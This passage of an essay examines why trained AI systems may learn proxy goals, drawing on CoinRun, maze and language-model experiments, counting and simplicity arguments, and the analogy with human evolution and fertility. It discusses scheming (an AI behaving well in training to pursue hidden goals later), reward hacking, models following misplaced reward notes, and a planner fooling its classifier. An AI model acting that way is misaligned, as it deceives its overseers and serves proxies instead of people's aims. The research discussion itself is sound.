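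The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this kind of failure goal misspecification, in which the goal given to the system is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. It describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, occurs when a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. In the office case, plan E would result from misspecification and plan F from misgeneralisation.

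A network may not learn the base objective even when the training record contains enough information to identify it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a training environment where the reward depends on a lamp, which turns on ten seconds after a button is pressed and at no other time. Because the reward comes only after the delay, an observer could work out that it is for the light, not the press. But an agent that maximizes presses and one that maximizes light both press the button as often as they can, so they receive the same reward.

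### What behaviour reveals about an objective

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an objective from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave an early formal treatment in 2000 and showed that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because then no action is better than another. Ng and Russell had to add criteria to select one reward function, such as preferring those under which departures from the observed behaviour would lose the most reward.

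Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because some changes to a reward function, such as doubling every reward, leave the ranking of policies unchanged. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) cites Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, who call this representational unidentifiability. They distinguish it from experimental unidentifiability, in which two reward functions fit the observed behaviour but would favour different behaviour in some other situation. The three objectives in the table have this second problem, as the hospital evacuation request shows.

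In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Joar Skalse and colleagues worked out which reward functions would still fit several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons, even if the data were unlimited. Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred reward is used. It may not affect the best policy in the original environment but may affect it greatly after the environment changes.

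People's mistakes make it harder to infer their goals from their choices. An administrator who picks plan E may want a safe evacuation and misjudge the plan, or may want an impressive document and judge the plan correctly. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that even an observer who knew everything about a person's behaviour could not separate what the person wants from how well they pursue it. Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this, because some clearly wrong explanations are about as simple as the simplest ones that fit the behaviour. The observer needs further assumptions, such as that people want to survive fires.

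*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2026 paper, formally defines a similar ambiguity for the goals of trained agents. Such results limit what can be concluded from a record of choices, but they do not predict what a network will learn. Even if the record fits many objectives, training ends with one particular set of weights, which depends on the learning method as well as the data.

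### Fodor's frogs and the breeder

The philosopher Jerry Fodor used a similar ambiguity to attack the theory of natural selection. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) quotes his example of a frog that snaps at flies. Where small black dots in the air are usually flies, a frog that aims at dots catches as many flies as one that aims at flies, so selection for catching flies favours neither frog. Fodor concluded that natural selection cannot favour one of two traits that always occur together.

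Fodor thought that a breeder could select for one of two traits that always occur together. Breeders have intentions, so there is a fact about which trait they would choose if they could get one without the other. A breeder might want calm dogs and not care about their ears, even if every calm dog in the kennel had floppy ears. Nature has no intentions and, in Fodor's view, nothing else that could determine which trait is selected for.

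Critics replied that causes can determine which trait was selected for. Elliott Sober had earlier described a toy that sorts balls through holes of decreasing size. If the smallest balls are all green, only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small, so there is selection of green balls but selection for smallness. Ned Block and Philip Kitcher likewise argued that biologists can ask which of two linked traits made the difference to survival and reproduction, without assuming that nature intends anything.

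This is a good answer to Fodor's general attack, since flies nourish frogs and black dots do not. But it doesn't settle what an individual frog aims at, because both kinds of frog catch the same flies. Belrose and Pope report that Alex Rosenberg objects to the question itself, because he thinks that no precise inner goal exists for selection to identify and that people read goals into regularities of behaviour. Even if he is right, the two kinds of frog would behave differently around black pellets thrown into the air.

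Fodor's breeder also has less of an advantage over nature than it seems. An intention about floppy ears changes the next generation only when the breeder acts on it, for example by finding a calm dog with upright ears and breeding from it. Similarly, a manager may want plans that work rather than plans that look thorough, but that preference affects the weights only if at least one of the manager's choices depends on the difference. People still have some advantage, because they can look for or create such cases. An experiment with a video game tested how much difference a few such cases make.

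### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Collecting the coin ended the level and gave a reward of 10, the only reward available. They then tested the agents in levels where the coin was placed at random.

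The agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. The researchers called this goal misgeneralization, to distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent would die or get stuck. The reward was correct throughout, but in training, moving right had always led to the coin.

The agent might have been looking for the wall that the coin had always been next to, rather than just moving right. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept moving right. Yet the critic, the component that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. So two components trained together on the same rewards had learned different proxies for the coin.

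Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels largely corrected the failure, making the agents much more likely to go for the coin in the test. Randomizing more levels helped further. The similarly titled *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the last 20% of each training level, and its agents then found coins anywhere in a level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent also learned the correct goal when it continued to learn on the test levels without receiving any information about rewards there.

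Two experiments in mazes make the result less reassuring. In one, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though location had become unreliable. In the other, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding trials in which the red line blocked its path, although nothing in the training data made colour more relevant than shape.

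Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and these agents may not represent any objective. But the experiments show that a correct reward can produce competent behaviour directed at the wrong thing. Hubinger and colleagues predicted this with their red-door example.

### The same failure in later work

Mixing in a few informative levels does not always work as well as it did in CoinRun. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level distinguishing if pursuing the proxy goal there can lead to a poor result on the true goal. They prove that, with scores between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues only the proxy can count as a success whenever the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the amount by which training may fall short of the best possible average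 score. If 1% of training requests are distinguishing, failing on all of them lowers the average by at most 0.01, which the training process may not correct.

In their experiments, ordinary training on randomly generated levels produced the wrong goal until the share of levels that distinguished it from the intended goal reached about 10% in two environments and about 1% in a third. The figure for CoinRun therefore doesn't apply to every environment.

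Their alternative trains the agent more often on levels where it has high regret, which is the difference between the best score possible in a level and the score the agent achieves. A second program searches for these levels. If the agent always runs to the corner, its regret is highest when the cheese is elsewhere, so it trains on more of those levels. The paper proves that a policy whose worst-case regret is nearly as low as possible cannot fall far short of the best possible score on any mixture of the available levels.

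The practical methods fell short of this guarantee, although they usually did better than ordinary training. In one maze, all of them learned the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced method succeeded with far fewer, but it needed the exact best score for every level. When it had to estimate that score in the most complex environment, it did worse than ordinary training. All the methods assume a reliable reward in the distinguishing levels, which the office assistant lacks if managers cannot tell which plan is faulty.

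Language models show a similar dependence. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on correctly answered multiple-choice questions. A note reading "Reward: 5" followed the correct option and "Reward: 0" followed each wrong one, so solving the question and following the notes gave the same answer. When "Reward: 5" followed a wrong option instead, the models chose that option in 97 to 100% of cases, compared with 12 to 16% for models trained without the notes.

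Training with "Temperature" or the invented word "Florp" in place of "reward" had the same effect, so the word itself was not the cause. An instruction to ignore the notes did not help in tests on two of the models. The note's reliability during training mattered a great deal. On a set of science questions, a model followed a misplaced note 5% of the time if notes had been right in half of the training examples, and 95% if they had always been right.

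Jia and Wu also trained one model by direct preference optimization, with the correct letter as the chosen output and a wrong one as the rejected output. This is closer to training on managers' picks. Jia and Wu could measure only which letter the model ranked first as its next output, not its finished answers. The model ranked the misplaced letter first in 81% of cases with the weaker of two penalties for moving away from the starting model, and in 62% with the stronger penalty.

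Unlike the CoinRun agents, these models often retained the intended skill. Without the notes, they still answered an average of 72 to 78% of the main questions correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test on those questions would have missed the problem. But on mathematics questions, accuracy without the notes was 32 to 41%, compared with over 80% in models trained with less reliable notes. Jia and Wu caution that such outputs alone do not show an internalized goal.

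*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) examined a simpler case of confounding, in which the correct answer in the training data was always option A. The models learned to favour that position, even on kinds of questions that were not in the training data. Further training on unbiased examples reversed this preference unevenly.

### Counting the possible goals

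One argument is that training will probably produce a wrong objective, because many objectives fit the record and only one of them is intended. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of this argument, which is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, an X is much more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Hubinger and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that most mesa-optimizers that do well in training will be pseudo-aligned, because each objective the data cannot rule out provides another way to be pseudo-aligned.

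Belrose and Pope object that this kind of argument would also prove that neural networks cannot learn. Their main target is Joe Carlsmith's claim about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well in training so that it can pursue hidden goals later, but the objection is more general. They consider a network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all 992 examples has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers for most other pairs. Judging by this count alone, we would expect the network to fail on new pairs, but trained networks do generalize to them.

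Networks can represent bad functions, which fit the training data but fail on other data. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to behave this way. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but were right less than 53% of the time on a two-way test, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5%, so gradient descent did not lead to the bad solutions even though they existed close to the good one.

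Belrose and Pope conclude that the error is the principle of indifference, the rule that every possibility deserves equal probability unless there is a reason to favour one. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If one divides them into an event happening and not happening, the rule gives every event a probability of one half.

The objection defeats an argument based on numbers alone, but it does less to show that networks learn the intended goal. The new addition problems were of the same kind as the training problems, whereas the argument from evolution concerns situations that differ from those in training. The CoinRun agents also generalized well to new levels of the same kind, but they ran past the coin when it was somewhere else.

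Belrose and Pope also argue that an objective inside a system need not make its behaviour coherent or cunning. They describe a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and uses a classifier, a program trained to sort cases, to choose the plan least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With more searching, they expect this system to find plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room continually and never operating. They do not expect it to blackmail anybody. This is a fair reply to the fear of scheming, but the patient still gets no operation, so the system can fail badly without scheming.

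### The bias towards simple solutions

What a network learns from ambiguous data depends on its inductive bias. Zack Davis's *The Standard Analogy* presents a fictional argument between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia says that many more settings of a network's weights correspond to simple functions than to complicated ones. She says training is roughly like starting with random networks and keeping those that fit the data, so most of the remaining networks compute something simple.

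Bayes' rule makes the role of the bias explicit. For two objectives, O₁ and O₂,

P(O₁ | picks) / P(O₂ | picks) = [P(picks | O₁) / P(picks | O₂)] × [P(O₁) / P(O₂)].

If both objectives fit the picks equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1. The odds after training then equal the odds before it, which represent the inductive bias, and adding more picks of the same kind doesn't change them.

Doomimir partly agrees. He expects that the shortest program that does modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) correctly up to some enormous number will also work for larger numbers, although countless other programs fit the smaller cases equally well. He denies that this supports a general rule. Success depends on the task, the new inputs and the search method, and a goal that people care about may not be the simplest one that fits.

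Davis debated the same point with the writer Duncan Sabien. Sabien had compared training to drawing a few lines that a shape must not cross. The intended shape avoids the lines, but so do many strange ones. When asked whether the simplest shape was the most likely, he replied that the tests check only some dimensions, so a shape may look simple on the page and be strange in a third dimension that nobody checks. He gave the example of tigers, which selection made hard to see for prey that confuse orange with green, but not for humans. He accepted that networks favour simple functions but doubted that this bias is strong enough to remove the problem.

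Davis answered that the picture wrongly treats every shape that passes the tests as equally likely, as the counting argument does. In his view, a pessimist has to explain why the simplest function that fits the data would be bad, and the difficulty is then to choose data that imply the desired behaviour. Sabien replied that people do not know which data to choose and that perfect data alone would not be enough.

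Davis is right that the strange shapes need to be weighted, not just counted. But Sabien's example shows a different gap, because simplicity doesn't help if the selector never sees the relevant difference. A tiger's orange coat is simple to explain, and it survived selection because prey could not detect it, just as an administrator who doesn't know about the lifts cannot detect the fault in plan E.

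Steven Byrnes argued in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay that counting and simplicity are two versions of the same calculation. A short description leaves the rest of the system free to vary, so a larger number of complete systems match it. After reading this, Davis lowered his rating of the essay, which he had praised for its central point. Byrnes added that a sufficiently capable schemer could give the right answers in training no matter what its goal was, and that counting goals matters mainly for such a system. He thought the CoinRun agents were far too simple to do this.

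A single wrong objective that is simpler than the intended one can change the likely result, even when a thousand more complicated ones would hardly matter. Suppose an objective that takes L bits to describe has a weight of 2^(−L), and the intended objective takes 40 bits. A thousand wrong objectives of 60 bits each would together have about one thousandth of the intended objective's weight, while a single wrong objective of 37 bits would have eight times the intended objective's weight.

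### Whether the simplest fitting objective is the intended one

CoinRun supports both sides of this debate. When the coin was always on the right, the agents learned the easier rule, "move right". When the coin was placed at random in 2% of the levels, "move right" no longer fitted every level, and the agents mostly went for the coin. Davis pointed out that they could have learned a bizarre rule that matched the exceptions and failed elsewhere. The bias towards simple solutions would predict that they didn't, and it also explains why they ignored the coin in the original version.

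People cannot easily tell in advance which solution will be simple for a network. "Reach yellow things" and "reach lines" sound equally simple in English, yet the maze agent strongly favoured colour. Jia and Wu suggest simplicity bias as an explanation for the reliance on notes, but they did not measure how complex the competing rules were. Without that measurement, calling the learned rule the simplest one does not explain why the network learned it.

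For the office assistant, resembling past picks seems the easiest objective, because it only requires comparing new plans with earlier ones. Predicting picks requires some knowledge of managers, and serving the managers' aim requires knowledge of lifts, fires and furniture. A language model already knows much of this from its general training, so the intended objective may take little extra learning. But the models in Jia and Wu's main experiment knew how to answer the questions and still followed a misplaced note.

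More varied requests would probably remove the objective of resembling past picks. If the record included hospital evacuations, managers would reject plans like F, and copying office moves would no longer fit the record. The same kind of correction worked in CoinRun. But varied requests would not separate serving the user's aim from predicting the user's picks, because the game always gave its reward for the coin, while a manager may reward plan E. More picks like that would strengthen the wrong objective, and a bias towards simple solutions would not correct it.

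The company would need to judge plans by something other than how they read. For example, it could run evacuation drills with several plans and train the assistant on the results. Such tests cost far more than picks, and it is uncertain how much of the training they would have to make up. The figures of 2% for CoinRun and up to about 10% for the mazes come from small game-playing agents, and a language model that has already learned from a lot of text may need a smaller or larger share.

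## How natural selection shaped what humans want

Natural selection has run for far longer than any laboratory experiment, and it has produced systems much more capable than a game-playing agent. People can also report some of what they want. This makes humans the best-known case for comparing what a process selects for with the goals of what it produces.

### From genes to adult wants

The taste for sugar illustrates the process. People inherit different versions of the same genes, called alleles, and some alleles affect how the brain develops. Suppose one allele made sugar slightly more rewarding, so that its carriers ate more ripe fruit and had 1% more surviving children than other people. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers would then grow by 1% each generation, according to the replicator equation. Leaving aside chance and the complications of sexual inheritance, the allele would need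 about 1,390 generations to spread from one person in a thousand to 999 in a thousand. At 25 years per generation, that is roughly 35,000 years.

Such an allele helps to build a reward circuit but contains no description of fruit. In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a taste bud as a molecular sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry. When a child eats a ripe fig, the signal from the taste buds makes the child want similar food again.

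The next step is within-lifetime learning, which an animal's brain does after birth, guided by reward signals that its genes helped to set up. A forager learns which trees bear figs and in which month, and a city child learns which shop sells chocolate. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts this with simpler organisms, in which selection produced fixed behaviours such as growing towards light. In the essay's example, selection gave humans hunger, and a person works out that a slice of Swiss cheese from the fridge will satisfy it.

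An adult's want for chocolate cake is therefore two steps away from the selection standard. Eating sugar once went together with leaving more children, so selection favoured a circuit that responds to sugar. Experience then attached the want to cake, which did not exist when that circuit evolved. Experience can also weaken a want. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay chewed chocolates and spat them out for 15 minutes a day over three days, and reported not much liking chocolate for more than a year afterwards. This is an anecdote, and disgust at the procedure could explain it, but the reader's taste buds had presumably not changed.

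### Carrying out adaptations

Inclusive fitness takes account of relatives as well as a person's own children. A child carries half of a parent's genes, and a niece or nephew shares a quarter of an aunt's or uncle's on average. An allele that led a woman to forgo one child so that her sister could raise three more would tend to spread, because 3 × 1/4 is more than 1 × 1/2. People who help with their sisters' children generally do so because they are fond of them, not because they have done this calculation.

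In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, described individual organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". In a passage quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, they explain that natural selection cannot respond to one organism's particular situation by fitting its behaviour to it. The wiki adds that if taste buds did maximize fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients might begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

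Yudkowsky argues that anyone who deliberately aimed at inclusive fitness would never eat a cookie unless they were starving. Taste buds exist because a long line of ancestors liked sugar, ate fruit and had children, but their present effects may include obesity and fewer children. He compares a taste bud to a screwdriver designed for a particular kind of screw. That purpose exists in the designer's mind, so the screwdriver does not change shape when someone tries it on a different screw.

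Selection could in principle adjust the taste for sugar to modern conditions, but it has had little time, since sugar has been cheap for perhaps ten generations. Even if carriers of a gene for liking sugar had 1% fewer surviving children in each of those generations, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers would have fallen by only about a tenth.

### The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

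Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this account to AI in chapter 4 of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, and a taste for sweetness helped them do so while sugar was scarce. Once humans could change their surroundings, they found ways to satisfy their desires without the benefits that had made those desires useful. They invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies practically no energy, and contraception, which lets people have sex without having children.

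Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an alien who studies early humans and tries to predict what their descendants will like to eat, but doesn't think of ice cream. They expect the link between an AI system's training and its eventual goals to be similarly complicated, and perhaps unpredictable even in principle.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, their online supplement to the chapter, explains why selection did not produce a desire for fitness. A squirrel that stored nuts as part of a plan to reproduce would have to understand winter, food and mating. Squirrels' ancestors had to survive winters before they had brains that could do this, and random variation could much more easily produce an urge to hide nuts. The urge is useful but crude. In the few studies that the supplement mentions, squirrels left more than 70% of their hidden nuts unrecovered. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water,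 but they ignored visible leaks that people had made silent.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that gradient descent works similarly, because it tends to strengthen whichever mechanism most easily improves behaviour at the time. They suggest that chatbots which flatter their users have acquired something like the squirrel's urge. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares added that a small difference between what humans pursued and what helped them reproduce became large after a "technological upgrade" let people make fast food and Oreos.

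Human evolution supports the weak conclusion that a system's goals can differ from the standard used to select it. Even severe critics of the analogy between evolution and AI training accept this. The evidence is thin for the stronger conclusion that the goals of trained AI systems will differ from that standard in ways nobody can predict, because humans are the only species that has invented anything like sucralose, a sweetener with no calories.

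Predictability also depends on what an observer knows. An alien who knew only that selection favours passing on genes could not predict that people would make ice cream. An alien who had also examined the human tongue would know that sugar, fat and salt are rewarding, and might well expect people to combine them once they could. Someone who knew that the sweetness sensor responds to a molecule's shape rather than its energy content could even have foreseen something like sucralose.

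Some readers defend the chapter by pointing out that the book does not draw its strongest conclusion from evolution alone. The book also claims that developers will miss some unintended goals and find others hard to correct, and that some may appear only after a system has thought for longer or built further AI systems. Human evolution offers little evidence for these additional claims, because nobody inspected early humans for unwanted goals or tried to correct them.

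### Fewer children and fewer descendants

The contraception example assumes that people leave fewer descendants than they could because they want other things. Low birth rates alone do not establish this. Mace points out in *When not to have another baby* that maximizing births is not the same as maximizing reproductive success. A "Darwinian demon" that reproduced as fast as possible would not succeed in the real world, because parents also have to raise their children.

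Studies of foragers give mixed evidence on how well people once struck this balance. Births among !Kung women in southern Africa averaged about 48 months apart. The National Research Council's *Offspring* (2003) describes an analysis that found this spacing produced the most surviving children, but later researchers criticized the analysis. Among the Ache of Paraguay, the gaps between births were longer than the calculated optimum. That result could be misleading, because healthy women may both have children closer together and lose fewer of them. Short gaps would then look better than they would be for other women.

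*When fecundity does not equal fitness* used church records of three generations of Finns from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before modern healthcare. It found evidence of a trade-off between how many children people had and how well those children did. Selection could therefore favour wanting fewer children than people could physically have.

In the same way, modern parents might end up with more descendants by having fewer children, if those children grow up richer and leave more descendants themselves. Many evolutionary demographers have proposed this, according to *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*. Hillard Kaplan and colleagues tested the idea in 1995 with data on 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Men with more children also had more grandchildren. Children from smaller families tended to have more education and higher incomes, but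 this did not make up for there being fewer of them.

Researchers from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine later studied a longer period, using records of 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929 and of their descendants. Having few children and having a high social position both predicted greater social and economic success across four generations, but neither predicted more descendants. The social and economic benefit of a small family was largest for people who were already well off. The Royal Society's *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success* (2012) reports that small families reduced the long-term number of descendants, and that the researchers rejected the idea that low fertility eventually leads to more of them.

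These studies compare families that differed in other ways too, and four generations are a short time in evolution. But extra wealth should have begun to produce extra descendants in that time, and it didn't. This is good evidence that many people in rich societies leave fewer descendants than they could.

### Why birth rates fell

Contraception only partly explains the fall in fertility. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, date the first large declines in most of Europe and North America to between 1880 and 1920, decades before the contraceptive pill. They attribute the change to the loss of a direct biological link between wealth and fertility. Foragers' wealth was mostly food, and a well-fed woman conceives more easily, so parents who obtained more food also tended to have more children. Money and land do not directly affect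 ovulation.

Parents still respond to the chance of giving their children a better start, but in a modern economy a better start requires years of schooling. They spend more on each child and begin having children later. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that, as a result, people have fewer children, and more wealth and consumption, than would maximize fitness.

The link between status and having children has also weakened. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* reports that studies of small-scale societies often found that people with more wealth and status had more children, though not everywhere. In societies with modern markets, the association is inconsistent and sometimes reversed. A desire for status could therefore have helped people have children fairly well for a long time, but could now lead someone to spend their most fertile years on a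 career.

However, some of the shortfall does not reflect what people want. Kaplan and colleagues argue that many people delay having children and then find that they can no longer have as many as they wanted. If a couple wanted three children and had one, their goals do not explain the two missing births. In the terms Langosco and colleagues used for game-playing agents, this part of low fertility is a capability failure. A count of births does not distinguish capability failures from differences in goals, so it overstates how far people's goals differ from the selection standard.

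### Whether selection is now raising fertility

Natural selection is still acting on humans. If people who want more children have more of them, and their children inherit some of that desire, the desire should become more common. In simulations based on the population of England and Wales, even modest correlations between mothers' and daughters' fertility raised population growth substantially. Such correlations can come from upbringing as well as genes.

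*Evolution Fertility and the Ageing Population* models how fertility recovers after a change in the environment reduces it. In the model, alleles associated with higher fertility spread and birth rates rise again over time, even if genetic differences in fertility are fairly small. The paper proposed that a rise in birth rates in developed countries was the start of a lasting increase, but birth rates in most of those countries have fallen since.

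By contrast, *Current global status of male reproductive health*, a review, suggests that selection for high-fertility genes has weakened and that assisted conception may keep genes for poor fertility in the population. This could be true of physical fertility even if selection for the desire to have children is getting stronger. Fertility treatment makes physical fertility less important to how many children a person has, while contraception makes wanting them more important. Selection may thus be starting to favour wanting children over merely wanting sex. However, culture changes much faster than gene frequencies and could easily hide or reverse such a trend for many generations.

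### Whether fitness was ever the target

Some critics say the argument misdescribes what selection does. In their view, selection favours particular traits, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them. Imagine 100 moths in a wood with pale trees. Thirty-six have two alleles for light wings, 48 have one for light wings and one for dark, and 16 have two for dark wings. Birds find the darker moths more easily, so all 36 of the lightest moths survive to breed, but only 36 of the intermediate moths and 8 of the darkest do.

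If each survivor contributes 100 eggs or sperm to the next generation, the 120 copies of the light allele become 5,400, and the 80 copies of the dark allele become 2,600. The light allele's fitness is therefore 45 and the dark allele's is 32.5. The light allele's share rises from 60% to 67.5%. The critics find it odd to call this selection for fitness, because the birds' behaviour favoured lightness, and 45 just measures how much. When factory soot darkened trees in parts of England during the Industrial Revolution, dark moths had the advantage.

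On this account, we should compare what people want now with the particular desires that selection favoured. Early humans who cared for their children left more descendants, and most people still care for theirs. In a survey published in 2022, 22% of respondents neither had nor wanted children, so a large majority had or wanted them. Sex alone was never enough to leave descendants, because a neglected baby soon dies, so selection always depended on other desires too. People who choose a career over a third child may be weighing desires their ancestors also had, but in circumstances that lead to a different choice.

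Defenders of the analogy reply that an unchanged desire can lead to radically different behaviour. Some desires, such as the urge to blink, are closely tied to an action. Others leave the action open, so they can have new consequences whenever new actions become possible. People have always feared disease, but that fear, together with curiosity and concern for others, did not lead them to eradicate smallpox until the twentieth century.

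Sperm donation is a clearer example. Some donors have hundreds of children with little effort or expense, yet very few men donate for that reason, even among those who understand what it would do for their fitness. The critics answer that early humans had no sperm banks, so selection could not have favoured using them. That is true, but it supports the defenders' argument, since a man who aimed at fitness would donate even though his ancestors could not.

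The critics are right that the particular things selection favoured predict what humans want better than an abstract standard does. By the same reasoning, we should expect the office assistant to retain what the managers' picks reinforced, such as gradual schedules and careful detail. This makes its behaviour less mysterious than the strong conclusion implies, but the behaviour might still be wrong for a new request. For example, the assistant might apply its gradual scheduling to a hospital evacuation and propose moving one ward per week.

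### Whether human numbers count as success

Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that the human case is a success. In his view, natural selection optimizes for something like the number of copies of the genes that define humans. He estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well by this measure as a typical great ape species. Few people consciously aim at fitness, but Cannell judges by the result, and he thinks a design that relied on conscious calculation alone would probably have done worse.

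Cannell also argues that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, there should be traces of other species that developed technology and then died out, such as the remains of intelligent dinosaurs or the ruined cities of early relatives of elephants. Archaeologists have found none. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, as Cannell partly acknowledges, because people can consider the evidence only if their own ancestors kept reproducing. The absence of traces may also mean only that such intelligence rarely evolves.

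One commenter objected that selection within a species favours alleles that increase their share of the population, not alleles that increase the total population. Suppose that each individual without a certain allele leaves 1.00 − 0.2p surviving offspring, where p is the share of individuals that carry it, and each carrier leaves 1.05 − 0.2p. Carriers always leave more offspring than the others, so the allele spreads to everyone. Each individual then leaves only 0.85 offspring, and the population shrinks by 15% each generation. Something similar happens when bushes evolve trunks. The first trees take light from their neighbours and spread, but once every plant is a tree, each spends energy on its trunk and produces less fruit than the bushes did.

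Another reader objected that, by this standard, an allele that cut a population from a million to ten would be a complete success if all ten survivors carried it. Cannell replied that selection also acts between groups and species, which works against alleles that harm the whole population. The first commenter thought selection between species was much weaker than selection within them. The commenter also complained that Cannell had taken the most striking outcome of a long process and declared that the process had been a search for it.

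The first commenter has the better account of how alleles spread. Under Cannell's definition, a species could count as a success for reasons unrelated to what its members want. The human population grew enormously as people learned to farm and to prevent disease, which they did mainly to feed themselves and keep their families alive. The wants that selection produced have been compatible with a very large population, but this does not show that anyone wants one, just as strong sales of the office assistant would not show what the assistant steers towards.

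Cannell's argument weakens one version of the pessimistic case, which holds that any difference between a system's goals and the standard it was selected by leads to disaster by that standard. Human goals have differed from what natural selection favors for all of human history, and the human population grew through most of it.

### What selection passes on

Another objection is that selection spreads heritable traits, which become more common when organisms have offspring that resemble them. Popular accounts often describe genes as if their goal were to make as many copies as possible of a particular molecule. By that standard, organisms could do well by carrying spare copies of their DNA in every cell, which would take very few resources. They generally don't, and mature human red blood cells don't even have a nucleus. Extra DNA inside one body does nothing to produce more organisms with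 the same traits.

Stated this way, the standard is closer to what people want than making more copies of a molecule, which few have ever wanted. Most people want there to be future people like themselves, and many want children of their own. On this view, humans are at least partly aligned with natural selection, and some of their departures from it are not goals. For example, hardly anyone who spends an evening watching short videos would say that this is what they want from life.

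The objection corrects a mistake, but wanting future people to be like oneself is broader than wanting descendants. A teacher may satisfy that desire through pupils, and adoptive parents may satisfy it through a child who shares none of their distinctive genes. Many people also want children among other things, and stop at two because they value their work or sleep. Under the selection standard, work and sleep would count only to the extent that they helped produce more descendants.

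One way to answer this objection without using the word "aligned" is to look at birth rates. They are far above what chance would produce, since a body and brain put together at random would leave no children, but far below the possible maximum. Women had 6.1 children on average in 70 populations that did not deliberately limit births, compared with 2.6 in 70 populations that did. Through sperm donation, a man could have hundreds. Whether humans count as aligned with selection is then a matter of interpretation. An AI system in the same position would do much of what its developers had selected for but pass up most opportunities to do more of it.

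However, the distance from the maximum may not be a failure of selection. Selection could presumably have given humans a stronger desire for children or a stronger sex drive, but people with such desires might have spent less time looking after their community and studying their surroundings, and more of their children might have died.

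## When a selector does best by instilling goals other than its own

If a stronger desire for children would have left early humans with fewer surviving descendants, selection did better by giving them other desires. Economists and computer scientists have modelled how this can happen. In their models, selection depends on one fixed standard, such as reproductive success, but the agents that score highest on it also want other things for their own sake, such as food or novelty. The agents misjudge risks, have too few children to learn from, or cannot find out what worked for their ancestors. These proxy goals partly make up for such limits, so selection favours them.

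### Wanting the act as well as the result

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people want anything other than successful descendants. In their model, an agent makes a single decision, whether to accept or reject an option such as food that is risky to get. It succeeds with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects, where success could mean living long enough to reproduce. Both probabilities vary from one occasion to the next. In a drought, for example, passing up a meal is more dangerous, so q is lower.

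The agent cannot observe p and q directly. It receives a noisy signal of each, s_p and s_q, and uses a rule φ to turn each signal into an estimate. The true advantage of accepting and the agent's estimate of it are

Δ = p − q and δ = φ(s_p) − φ(s_q).

The agent must apply the same rule to every signal, even if one is reliable and another is worthless. Samuelson and Swinkels use this important restriction to represent the fact that no brain has a separate, accurate rule for every situation.

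The agent's wants take the form of utilities, which are numbers for how much it values something. Success has utility x, failure has utility 0, and accepting the option has utility y whatever happens afterwards. Multiplying x and y by the same positive number changes no decision, so x can be 1. If y is 0, the agent eats only because it expects eating to help it succeed. If y is positive, it also likes eating. Two rules then matter:

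Best for success: accept when Δ > 0.

What the agent does: accept when y + δ > 0.

Mutations produce agents with different values of y, and those that succeed most often come to dominate the population. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that the true advantage of accepting does not, on average, fall as the agent's estimate rises. They then prove that the best y satisfies

E(Δ | δ = −y) = 0.

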